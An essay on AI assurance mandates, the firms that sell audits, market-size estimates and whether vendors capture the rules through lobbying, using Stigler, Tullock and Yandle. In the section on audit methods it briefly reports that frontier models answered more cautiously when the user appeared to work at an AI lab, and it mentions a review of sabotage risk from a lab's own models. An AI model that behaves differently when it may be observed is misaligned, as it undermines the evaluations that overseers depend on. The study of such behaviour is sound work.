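# AI safety vendors as lobbyists and the risk of capture in AI assurance mandates

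## AI assurance, the rules that require it and the firms that sell it

AI assurance is the work of checking an AI system, or the company that builds or uses it, against stated criteria and reporting the findings to people who will rely on them. Few of these people, who may be job applicants, hospitals, investors or regulators, could inspect the system themselves. Assurance here means checks by an outsider, not a company's tests of its own products. An assessor is the outsider who does the checking, whether their job title is auditor, evaluator, certifier or verifier. An assurance vendor is an organization that earns money from audits, tests, certificates or monitoring tools.

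Most buyers have wanted assurance to protect their reputations, according to *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a study of the British market by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Lawmakers are now moving to require it. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, a bill on the most powerful AI models. *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the bill's requirement for independent audits as its main novelty. On December 3, 2026, the Trump administration's AI task force set deadlines with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The six companies are to hire external safety auditors by December 31, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

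An assurance mandate is a rule that requires companies to obtain assurance or gives a legal advantage to those that do. Some vendors argue for mandates and help shape them. These vendors know the subject better than most legislators do, and they would also collect fees for the assurance work.

### Four jobs that share a name

People use "audit" to mean several kinds of work, so a legislature that asks for one kind can get another. Suppose, for example, that an employer uses software that scores job applications and recommends whom to interview.

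An audit of compliance establishes whether the employer has done what a rule demands. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers tools of this sort, demands a bias audit by an independent auditor and certain disclosures, so the assessor looks for the audit and the disclosures. Much of this is paperwork. A technical evaluation deals with the tool itself. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, describe it as an examination of a system's inputs and outputs for properties such as accuracy or bias. Here the assessor would run applications through the software and compare how often it recommends men and women. An employer can pass either check and fail the other. Every notice may be in place while the tool favors one group, or a fair tool may lack its notice. (New York's "bias audit" is, in these terms, a technical evaluation that a compliance audit then looks for.)

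A certificate is an assessor's formal statement that a product or an organization met a published standard. For AI, the usual standard is ISO 42001, an international standard that covers who in an organization is responsible for AI, how the organization assesses impacts and risks, and what it documents. If the company that makes the hiring tool held this certificate, an employer would learn something about the company's procedures, but not how the tool treats women or older applicants. SOC 2 is a related auditing standard that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants first developed for cloud services. As Langenbucher (2026) points out in *AI Gatekeepers*, a SOC 2 examination ends in an attestation, not a certificate, and sales material can easily blur the difference.

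Assessors can themselves be accredited, which means that a recognized body has examined them and confirmed that they are competent and impartial. In Britain that body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). Accreditation shows that the firm that tested the employer's hiring tool knows how to test, but it is not evidence about the tool itself. The European Union has a variant called a "notified body", a certifier that a member state designates to check products against a particular law. Langenbucher contrasts this designation with the licensing of financial auditors, which establishes general fitness to audit.

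The same four jobs exist for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, but they are much less settled than for the hiring tool. A technical evaluation might measure whether the model can help an attacker break into a network. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. A compliance audit would establish whether the developer followed its published safety policy or a statute. Some work falls between the two. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report assessing the risk of sabotage by its own models, so it was checking the company's reasoning as much as the models.

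Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" and count that review among the first to reach the lowest. The assessor relies heavily on what the company chooses to provide at the low levels, but can rule out material deception by the company at the highest. Brundage and colleagues judge the top two levels not yet feasible. They wrote in January 2026 that frontier auditing, which they define as requiring deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist, and they called for a program to accredit frontier auditors. A developer can obtain an ISO 42001 certificate today, but that again covers management rather than what the model can do.

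A rule for the hiring tool can specify a number and how to calculate it, but nobody has an equivalent for a frontier model. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reported in September 2026 that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of this kind. The methods also have problems. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. A mandate that requires an "audit" without defining it leaves the standard and methods for someone else to decide, possibly a vendor.

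The word "independent" also needs care. Groves and colleagues call an assessment second-party when the assessor has a contract with the company under review, and third-party when it has none. An auditor hired by the developer is therefore a second party in their usage, but legislators and journalists generally call it a third party. Groves and colleagues concede that the line is often unclear in practice.

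### Four ways to create a customer

A government can require audits directly, as the Illinois bill does for large developers. It can require assurance before a product is sold, as the EU does with outside conformity assessments for certain medical devices and machinery. The EU's AI Act extends those assessments to the AI inside these products. A government can also offer legal protection to companies that join voluntary testing panels, as California's SB 813 would have done in its 2025 form, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Or it can make audits a condition of procurement, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for frontier AI.

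These four differ in what the customer is paying for. Under a direct duty, the company needs a report that the regulator will accept, and if the regulator accepts any report, the cheapest will do. A license gives the assessor more power, since a refusal can keep a product off the market. The classic theory of gatekeepers, which Langenbucher reviews, rests on the same idea that a private party can stop misconduct by withholding its cooperation, and can do so best when the law requires that cooperation.

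When certification brings a legal advantage, a company compares the certificate's price with the lawsuits it expects to avoid, so a certificate may be worth a great deal even if it contains little information. A purchasing condition affects only companies that want to sell to the government. It also lets the government, as the buyer, refuse a poor audit if someone in the purchasing office can recognize one.

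Several American proposals rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems or their developers. In the strongest proposals, such as one in Massachusetts, IVOs would see models in advance and could question the companies, as Irwin (2026) explains in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*.

Demand can also grow without any mandate. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the White House accord "nonbinding", yet the accord has given six very rich companies a deadline for hiring an auditor. *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*, from the British technology trade body techUK, describes investors who want assurance evidence before they commit money and insurers who consider it when they decide on coverage. Part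 of a market credited to a mandate might therefore have appeared anyway.

### The sellers

Accounting firms are well known and have long experience reviewing confidential records. They sell "AI audits" as an extension of their existing work, and PwC is reportedly the furthest along. They also have the conflicts of interest that financial regulators have fought for decades, above all the temptation to sell consulting to the companies they audit.

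Cybersecurity assessors such as Schellman check companies against security standards and now also against AI standards. In November 2026 Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, published an opinion article, *Schellman CEO* (2026), about a "giant loophole" in the White House accord. A note beside the article discloses that Schellman provides the accredited AI assurance services the article discusses.

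Specialist algorithm auditors are mostly young firms with a narrower range of services. ORCAA, founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, audits algorithms for companies, regulators and prosecutors. BABL AI's services include the bias audit that New York City requires. Credo AI sells "policy packs" that help companies work through the EU's AI Act, ISO 42001 and similar texts, which is closer to preparing for an audit than to conducting one. Langenbucher observes that such newcomers lack the reputation that incumbents have built up. Fear of losing a good reputation is one of the usual restraints on dishonest or careless assessors, and it is weaker for these firms.

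Nonprofits such as METR and Transluce do much of the technical evaluation of frontier models. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*), but some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Evaluators in general also depend on developers for access to unreleased models. The nonprofits compete with commercial contractors such as Booz Allen, a defense and technology contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI told Curi that many existing evaluations measure performance but omit matters such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities.

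Standards, testing and insurance companies make up the rest. BSI, the British standards body, sells a service that tests algorithms and datasets. TÜV, the German inspection group, is a likely notified body under the EU's AI Act. The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) has proposed an underwriting standard under which insurers could offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models. Unlike the other sellers, an insurer pays when the insured system does damage, which gives it a reason to want accurate audits.

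Different laws benefit different sellers. Requiring an accredited certificate favors firms that already hold accreditation, requiring deep technical testing favors evaluators, and requiring continuous monitoring favors software companies. The most detailed public blueprint for frontier audits, by Brundage and colleagues, had contributors from METR, UL Solutions (a product-testing company) and AIUC, alongside many academics. It states that authorship does not imply endorsement by their employers. In so small a field, it is hard to avoid overlap between the people who propose audit rules and the organizations that could benefit from them, but this overlap is one reason to read the design choices closely.

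### The size of the market

No good figure exists for the size of the AI assurance market worldwide. The most careful estimate covers Britain and comes from DSIT, with economic analysis by the consultancy Frontier Economics. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) and Fortune Business Insights' *AI Governance Market Size, Share & Industry Analysis* both cover "AI governance", which is mostly software for tracking AI systems and the rules that apply to them. Another Gartner forecast (2026) covers a related market, tools that protect AI systems from attack. People sometimes quote its larger numbers as though they described assurance.

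| Producer | What the figure counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| DSIT | Value added by 524 UK suppliers of AI assurance, 2024 | £1.01 billion |
| DSIT | The part of that from 84 specialist firms | £0.36 billion |
| Gartner | Spending on AI governance, 2026 | $492 million |
| Fortune Business Insights | Global AI governance market, 2026 | $352 million |
| Gartner | Market for securing AI, 2027 | almost $4.8 billion |

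The British total alone is more than twice Gartner's figure for AI governance, which shows how little the categories overlap. DSIT's 524 suppliers include 225 AI developers and 33 companies that adopted AI and do assurance in-house, so the specialists' £0.36 billion is closer to what a reader would think of as the assurance market. The count excludes nonprofits, including some of the best-known evaluators of frontier models.

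Market forecasts deserve even less trust. In November 2024 DSIT estimated that the British market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at its recent rate. Ten months later the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) said the market could exceed £18.8 billion if barriers to AI adoption came down. Both estimates come from a ministry that wants the industry to grow. Gartner names regulation as the driver and expects AI rules to cover 75% of the world's economies by 2030, so its market forecast depends partly on governments adopting mandates.

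### Safety, income or both

A mandate can reduce harm, move money from AI companies and eventually their customers to assessors, or do both. Doing both is probably the usual result in industries where outside inspection works.

The unwanted outcome is compliance theater, activity that satisfies a mandate without lowering the risk or telling anyone how large it is. An audit that finds nothing wrong and changes nothing is still useful if it gives the public a sound reason for confidence. Brundage and colleagues, who favor audits, warn that audits could become theater without public oversight. The current state of the industry gives some support to this warning. The UK government describes the quality of what British vendors sell as "currently unclear" and cites a World Privacy Forum report which suggests that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could themselves cause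 harm.

The fact that vendors profit from a rule they asked for does not prove that the rule is a racket. Suppose a law requires a developer to pay an assessor $2 million a year for work that would cost $1.5 million in open competition, including a normal profit. The other $500,000 is rent, meaning income above what a seller could earn in open competition. The assessor can charge it because the law supplies the customer and few assessors qualify. If the audit leads the developer to repair a flaw that would have done $10 million of damage, society is $8.5 million better off, before counting the cost of the repair. If the audit changes nothing and informs nobody, $1.5 million of skilled work is wasted. The vendor earns the same rent in both cases, so its accounts do not show whether the audit was useful.

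High fees for assurance do not prove that anyone arranged them. Irwin reports that too few people have the skills to staff the IVOs that a strong law would need. A law that creates demand faster than people can learn the work will raise fees or lower quality, even if no vendor lobbied legislators. Nonprofit status does not guarantee good assurance either, since an evaluator without shareholders can still run a test that measures the wrong thing.

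Telling the two cases apart would take evidence of what the assessor measured, what the developer changed afterwards, and whether anyone outside could use the result. The pre-release tests by the British and American institutes are encouraging on the second point, because developers did fix what the testers found. This shows that outside testing can work, but the institutes are public bodies with no fee at stake, so it remains unclear whether testing that developers pay for will work as well. Desai's article should also be judged on evidence, and anyone can compare its claim of a loophole in the White House accord with the text. Schellman's income is a good reason to make that comparison, but it doesn't help predict the result.

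## Why firms that sell safety lobby for safety rules

Economists have long had a theory of why industries ask for regulation. With a few changes, it fits the firms that sell assurance and helps predict which rules they will request, who will join them and who will resist.

### Small groups with large stakes

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson asked why some groups organize to pursue a shared interest and others never do. Whatever a group wins from a government goes to all its members, including those who did nothing, so each member is tempted to leave the work to the others, which economists call free riding. Small groups whose members each have a lot at stake overcome free riding more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake.

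Suppose an audit law costs AI companies $18 million a year in audit fees, which they recover from 100 million customers. Each customer pays 18 cents, and hardly anyone will read legislation to save 18 cents. If three assessors split the fees equally, each takes in $6 million and can afford to send someone to every hearing.

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, turned this into a theory of regulation. He concluded that compact groups of producers organize better than consumers do, an idea that ProMarket (2021) traces to Olson. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) treated the government's power to coerce as a resource that an industry can use, and argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it.

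Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, help with substitutes and complements, and price-fixing. Butter producers, for example, would like the government to suppress margarine and encourage bread. Cash is less attractive than it looks, because new firms enter to share it unless the number of recipients is limited. Control over entry lets the existing firms keep their gains. Stigler pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since its creation in 1938.

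In this account, politicians grant an industry the rules it wants because voters vote rarely and on all issues at once, while the industry cares intensely about one decision and can offer votes and money. A legislator who refuses favors to ten industries makes ten determined opponents, while most of the many people spared a small cost never find out.

Stigler put the case too strongly. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of his article. His Chicago colleague Sam Peltzman soon produced a less one-sided version, *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), which showed that the costs of using politics limit both the size of the winning group and how much it gains. In Peltzman's model, politicians give every group with any influence a share of the benefits. A politician who gives an industry everything it asks for loses the support of the people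 who pay, so the politician stops where another favor would lose as much support as it wins.

A legislator who must satisfy vendors, developers and worried voters can do so with a law that requires audits but sets low standards for them. The vendors get fees, the developers get a small bill and few awkward findings, and the voters hear that outsiders now check AI. Compliance theater can therefore result from ordinary bargaining without anyone planning it.

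### What changes when the lobbyist sells compliance

An assurance vendor wants a rule for another industry, whereas Stigler's airlines and truckers wanted rules for their own. The nearest case on his list is airlines' support for federal airport subsidies, since an audit, like an airport, complements another product. A mandate helps the vendor more than a subsidy would, because it requires the customer to buy.

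But a mandate alone has the same drawback as a cash subsidy. If anyone may call themselves an AI auditor, newcomers will enter the market and competition will push fees down until the rent is gone. Vendors therefore have reason to also ask for limits on who may do the audits. Stigler expected every industry or occupation with enough political power to seek such limits on entry.

Free riding also makes vendors less likely to lobby when many of them would share the gains. If five vendors would share $20 million, each has $4 million at stake and may well pay for a lobbyist. With 200 vendors, each has $100,000 at stake and will probably wait for somebody else to act. The vendors that do lobby are therefore likely to be those that expect the rule to favor them in particular. An association can overcome this problem by selling its members something useful, such as training, and using the income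 to lobby. Stigler mentioned this idea, which Olson had developed, but noted that nobody had tested it.

Audit vendors would also face different opposition. Stigler's industries took a little from each of millions of people, while vendors of frontier audits would take a lot from a handful of companies much richer than they are. Based on the licensing of occupations, Stigler predicted that a small occupation working for one industry with few employers would struggle to obtain a license requirement, because the employers could easily combine against it. A large occupation that serves everybody would meet no organized opposition. Veterinarians were the only group in his state-by-state comparison with a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers, and states with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed them later. The evidence is thin, as Stigler conceded that his results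 were "not robust" and over half of his statistical estimates were not significant. But the reasoning is sound enough, and frontier auditors are worse placed than the veterinarians because there are far fewer frontier companies than farmers in a state.

Vendors and regulated companies want different things from a law. A regulated company usually prefers a weak rule, or one that hurts its rivals more than itself. A vendor prefers a rule that lasts, that regulators enforce, and that requires a new audit every year. The public may want all of that too, but the vendor's preference does not depend on whether the audits find anything.

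### Why vendors need allies

The economist Gordon Tullock compared a fight over a political favor to a lottery. Each side buys tickets by lobbying, and its chance of winning is its share of all the tickets sold. Suppose vendors would gain V1 from a mandate and developers would lose V2. If vendors spend x on lobbying and developers spend y, the vendors win with probability x/(x + y).

Each side keeps spending until one more dollar adds one dollar to its expected benefit. This happens when V1 × y/(x + y)² = 1 for the vendors and V2 × x/(x + y)² = 1 for the developers. Dividing one condition by the other gives x/y = V1/V2, so each side spends in proportion to what it has at stake, and the vendors' chance of winning is V1/(V1 + V2).

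Now suppose the vendors stand to gain $20 million and the developers stand to lose $100 million. The vendors spend about $2.8 million on lobbying, the developers spend about $13.9 million, and the vendors have a one-in-six chance of winning. Their expected winnings are $3.3 million, or just over half a million dollars after lobbying costs. On these numbers, a vendor gains little by lobbying alone.

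The numbers are invented, but vendors can generally be expected to have the smaller stake, because a developer loses the whole fee while the vendor gains only the part of it that is rent. In the earlier example of a $2 million audit that includes $500,000 of rent, the vendor's chance would be one in five. Counting the developer's staff time, delayed releases and the risk of an embarrassing report would lower it further. Unless the developers get something in return, they will nearly always have more reason to oppose a mandate than the vendors have to lobby for it.

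Among other simplifications, the model assumes that a dollar of lobbying is equally persuasive on either side and that legislators have no views of their own, so the one-in-six figure is not a forecast for any real bill. But the model does show that if vendors win a mandate against united developers, money alone is unlikely to be the reason, and it makes sense to look for whoever helped them.

### Who the allies would be

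Bruce Yandle gave the best-known account of such alliances. He joined the federal government in 1976 to review proposed regulations, and expected to teach economics to regulators who kept choosing expensive rules. Many of them already knew economics. More surprisingly, people from the regulated industries were sometimes afraid that he would get rid of the rules.

Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, explained this kind of lobbying using laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support them because they can sell liquor without competition from bars that day. Politicians can cite the Baptists' reason in public, so the bootleggers benefit without having to offer one of their own. The two groups don't need to meet or like each other. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called the theory "perhaps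 novel but crude", which is fair, but it has lasted because the pattern is common.

In the case of AI audits, the obvious Baptists are people who fear that AI will do serious harm, and vendors can play the bootleggers. An important difference is that auditors are paid to do what safety advocates want done, whereas bootleggers profit from selling the alcohol that Baptists want to abolish. The advocates can therefore hold auditors to that work. If the audits turn out to be meaningless, the advocates, unlike the vendors, have a reason to say so, and a coalition that looked solid before the vote may split afterwards.

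Regulators have interests too. Yandle assumed that they try to keep their own costs down, including those of mistakes and enforcement, and so prefer simple, uniform rules. It is easier to check that a company has a certificate on file than to judge whether an assessor understood a model. A vendor selling a standard checklist and an agency with a small staff may therefore agree on a rule that suits them both but measures very little.

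The less obvious allies are the largest developers. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a company might welcome a rule that costs it money. The paper points out that a large firm that cuts its prices to ruin a small one loses money at once, and usually more than the small firm does. Raising the rival's costs is cheaper and is profitable even if the rival survives, because a rival with higher costs sells less and the large firm can charge more. The paper notes that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. The strategy is profitable when it raises the price the dominant firm can charge by more than it raises that firm's own average cost.

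If every developer must buy a $3 million audit, the fee is 0.03% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 10% for a startup with $30 million. A flat fee does not change the cost of serving one more customer, so the startup would not necessarily raise its prices. But it might close or never open, and the large company would gain if the reduced competition let it raise prices by more than 0.03%.

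Peltzman later saw the same effect in rules that may do good overall. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he cited the expense of proving to the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective, which established companies manage far better than small innovators. He also cited the banking rules of 2010, which led many smaller banks to leave the business.

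The argument does not hold for AI laws that apply only to companies above a certain size or amount of computing. A startup below the threshold pays nothing, so large developers cannot use the law against it. They may still support the law for other reasons. Some may agree that audits are needed. Others may fear that staying away would lead to costlier rules, which R Street, a free-market think tank, gives as one reason companies help write them. And some may want legal protection in exchange for passing an audit, which California's SB 813 would have offered.

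A developer that changes sides is worth more to the vendors than a new supporter with the same amount at stake, because the switch also reduces the opposition. In the earlier contest between $20 million and $100 million, the supporters' chance was one in six. Adding safety advocates who care as much about the mandate as a group with $30 million at stake would give the supporters $50 million against $100 million and raise their chance to one in three. If instead the largest developers bear $60 million of the $100 million loss but expect to gain $90 million from weaker rivals or fewer lawsuits, they support the mandate with a net gain of $30 million. The supporters then have $50 million against $40 million, and their chance is about 56%. With the advocates as well, it is two in three.

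These sums assume that allies pool their efforts, which free riding makes difficult. Even so, they show why proposing legal immunity is so useful to a vendor. Immunity wins over the vendor's most powerful opponents, and the burden falls on people who would have sued, most of whom don't yet know they will have a reason to.

### Two mandates compared

The theory also implies that a law's choice of who must buy audits shapes the resulting assurance industry. One hypothetical law, a developer mandate, requires each of six frontier developers to buy a $3 million audit every year. Another, a deployer mandate, requires each of 20,000 businesses that use AI, for example in hiring or lending, to buy a $20,000 audit every year. The table describes an assessor that earns $6 million a year under either law.

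| | Developer mandate | Deployer mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that must buy an audit | 6 | 20,000 |
| Fee per audit | $3 million | $20,000 |
| Total fees per year | $18 million | $400 million |
| Clients of an assessor that earns $6 million | 2 | 300 |
| Share of its income lost if one client leaves | 50% | 0.3% |
| Hours of work the fee buys at $200 an hour | 15,000 | 100 |

Under the developer mandate, the assessor has time to do serious work but also has good reason not to upset anyone. If a harsh report drives away one client, the assessor loses half its income, and the staff it hired for that client will have little else to do. Only four other possible clients exist, and all of them will have heard about the report. The assessor can go easy on a client without being dishonest, by giving it the benefit of the doubt on each close question.

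Under the deployer mandate, the assessor can afford to lose any one client, but it is tempted to do less work. If it cuts each audit from 100 hours to 50 by reusing the same template, it saves $10,000 per audit, or $3 million a year across its 300 clients. An assessor in the developer market would lose the same amount with one client. Many buyers won't object to the shorter audits, and some will prefer an auditor who takes up less of their time. Competition then favors the firm with the lowest price and the fastest template. The assessor also isn't fully independent of its clients, because a reputation for strictness could drive away a hundred of them.

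The developer mandate should also be harder to pass, unless developers are divided or content with it, as some developers' support for the Illinois bill suggests they can be. Six developers with $3 million each at stake will notice the bill, while a business facing a $20,000 charge is unlikely to hire a lobbyist over it. Vendors therefore have reason to prefer the deployer mandate, which is worth 22 times as much in fees and has more scattered opponents. But businesses already belong to chambers of commerce and trade associations, which can object for all of them at little extra cost. Stigler also found that licensed occupations were less often employed by businesses, which have reasons to resist licensing.

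A remedy for one market can be useless in the other. A cap on the share of an assessor's income from any one client would do nothing under the deployer mandate, where no client provides much of that income, and would be nearly impossible to meet under the developer mandate, where there are only six clients. Minimum hours or spot checks of finished audits address the deployer problem, but a frontier auditor would still depend on its two clients.

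### What vendors want, and what the public wants

Vendors and the public share more interests than the word "bootlegger" suggests. Both want regulators to enforce the mandate, because when companies ignore it, vendors lose sales and the public loses the checks it was promised. Both also want protection from sham assessors. A careful assessor who needs 100 hours cannot match the price of someone who signs a form after two, and buyers who can't see the difference will pick the cheaper one. Minimum standards for assessors can keep the careful firm in business.

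The interests of these firms and the public diverge when a rule limits who is eligible to do assessments. Requiring assessors to show they can do the work serves the public, but requiring a certificate that only four firms hold serves those firms, even if all four are excellent. The two rules can look alike because both list qualifications and present them as a way to ensure quality. The difference is whether a competent newcomer could qualify within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost. Stigler's trucking example is a warning that such requirements can keep newcomers out for years. The number of licensed carriers fell steadily even though freight by truck grew immensely and more than 5,000 applications for new certificates arrived each year.

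Vendors also have reason to want a narrow mandate that requires the test they already sell. A firm that has built software to measure bias in hiring tools gains when the law defines an audit as that measurement. A narrow definition can still be better than none, but if the main danger lies elsewhere, the mandate becomes a subsidy for an existing product.

Immunity for audited companies makes audits more valuable to them, while immunity for assessors removes one of the few penalties for careless work. There is a case for limiting assessors' liability, because few small firms would audit a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them, and only the biggest accounting firms might remain. A liability cap would address that concern without excusing an assessor who was reckless or lied.

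A disinterested expert might also recommend some of what a vendor asks for, such as enforcement and open standards. But if the vendor also wants a closed list of approved vendors, a requirement to use its own test, and protection from lawsuits, someone else needs to make the case for each of those provisions.

### Vendors as a counterweight

Vendors' self-interest is not a reason for legislators to exclude them from the debate. When the $2 million audit leads to the repair of a $10 million flaw, the people with the most to gain are those the flaw would have hurt. They are scattered and don't know who they are, so they do not lobby. In Tullock's contest, the vendor therefore faces the developer alone and wins one time in five. If the potential victims could take part, the mandate's supporters would have $10.5 million at stake, including the vendor's rent, against the developer's $2 million,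 and they would win 84% of the time. In this case the vendor's lobbying, though selfish, moves the result towards the one that an organized public would have obtained.

The balance of lobbying gives this argument some weight. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them. Vendors also have a reason to stay involved after a bill passes. Advocates and journalists often move on, but a firm whose income depends on the law will notice attempts to repeal it or underfund the regulator.

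Safety advocates are also organized in support of safety rules, and R Street describes them as numerous and effective. More importantly, vendors are a counterweight to developers on whether audits should be required, but much less so on how strict the audits should be. Once the law is in force, developers are the vendors' customers, so a firm that argued for strict audits in the legislature may find a year later that strictness is bad for business. Nonprofits such as METR have less to lose, although they still need developers to give them access.

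Some writers use capture theory to argue for giving private assessors a larger role. R Street thinks large developers would bend public regulation to their advantage, and prefers competing private providers of governance, who would lose credibility and money if their assurances proved false. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also raises capture as an objection to a central government regulator. An agency can be captured, but private providers are vendors, with the same reasons as any other industry to seek a closed market. The threat of losing credibility and money also works only if customers want the truth about a model's safety, and those who buy an audit because the law requires one, or to avoid lawsuits, may not.

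### What it takes to prove capture

A profit motive is easy to find, so "capture" needs a stricter test. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define it as an industry intentionally directing regulation, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and towards its own. They mainly mean regulated industries but say that other interests could take the industry's place, so the definition can cover vendors.

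Carpenter and Moss ask three things of anyone who alleges capture. The accuser must say what the public interest required, specifically enough to be proved wrong. The accuser must show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the special interest. The accuser must also give evidence that the interest group acted, meant to cause the change, and was effective enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

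Suppose a draft bill lets any assessor who passes a public examination carry out audits, but the final version accepts only firms with one particular accreditation. Anyone who calls this capture would have to explain why the examination was adequate, document the change between drafts, and show that the accredited firms asked for the change and that their request probably caused it. Showing that those firms are now richer would not be enough, because almost any rule makes somebody richer.

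A boastful email would not prove capture either. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of railroad regulation, because the new Interstate Commerce Commission could be made "of great use to the railroads". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one man with a stake in the outcome expected. Similarly, if a vendor told investors that a bill would double its market, that would show a motive and perhaps a plan, but not that the vendor changed the bill.

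Hardly any case meets Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* objects that the definition is exceptionally demanding because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss themselves think the old Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest, but they find the proof incomplete. Their standard is right for accusing a named firm or claiming that a whole law is corrupt. But a legislator doesn't have to prove capture to strike out a clause such as an exclusive list of assessors. It is enough that nobody can give a good public reason for keeping it.

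The remedy also depends on how bad the capture is. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and strong when the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or replaced. In their conclusion, they suspect that most regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. An audit law that prevents real harm but overpays assessors would be at worst weakly captured, and the sensible response would be to open the market to more assessors. They also describe "corrosive" capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced, and think much of the recent discussion of capture concerns this kind. Vendors have little reason to help repeal a rule, but quietly weakening it in a way that preserves their fees might suit them as well as it suits their clients.

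### What studies of AI lobbying have found

Research on AI lobbying is recent and deals mainly with developers. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts in early 2024, mostly Americans in government, universities and civil society, and contacted nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most of the experts worried that industry would obtain weak rules or none, which is called corrosive capture and is the opposite of what Stigler described. Most did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. They mentioned agenda-setting more often than any other channel of influence, in 15 of the 17 interviews. These are informed opinions from a small group, and they predate the audit laws of 2026.

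The framework used by Wei and colleagues includes private regulators, academics and the media among the intermediaries through which companies can influence policy indirectly. Assurance assessors can therefore be targets of influence as well as sources of it.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that developers use safety techniques, including evaluations, to draw regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. They cite OpenAI's 2023 advice to the US government to concentrate on maturing the "nascent" practice of evaluation. Yew and Judge do not claim that the techniques fail to work, and the methods were in fact immature. Their argument shows that evaluators can find customers without a mandate, among companies that hope to avoid one. A vendor's financial interest may therefore lie in voluntary testing, compulsory testing, or each at different times.

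The broadest survey is *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), which lists 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to the sponsorship of research, and identifies 249 instances in 100 news articles. Two people read each article separately, then discussed their differences and agreed on a joint answer. They initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, which suggests that reasonable people can differ over whether an event is capture at all. The results also depended on which articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles drawn from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 sampled from Reuters. Birhane and colleagues say that their study is descriptive and does not measure how much capture occurs, so the 249 instances are best read as a catalog of methods to look out for.

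For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and extracted the sources that each comment cited. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that industry can capture policy through the information in comments alone. They did not study private meetings, or whether the comments changed any rule.

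Tran and colleagues also found that a small cluster of organizations accounted for over half of all self-citations. Commenters of every type cited their own work, which is natural for anyone who has done relevant research. A vendor's self-citations deserve closer scrutiny because the cited work may describe the method it sells. The study sorted organizations into businesses, trade groups, universities, governments and civil society, with no separate category for assurance. A commercial auditor that asks for a mandate and a developer that opposes one would both count as businesses, so an average across the two would be a poor guide to either.

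## How to find out who asked for a mandate and what they would gain

In a day or two, a legislative aide can find in public records much of the evidence that Carpenter and Moss demand of anyone who alleges capture. The aide finds out who took a position on the bill, looks up what each of them sells, and compares the bill's drafts. For every change between drafts, the aide asks who gains customers, who loses competitors and who escapes a duty.

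California offers a well-documented case to practice on. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on September 9, 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 has a state agency designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. They are Chapters 179 and 178 of the 2026 statutes, respectively, though some commentary wrongly treats SB 813 as a bill that failed. Legislators replaced most of SB 813's original text before passing it.

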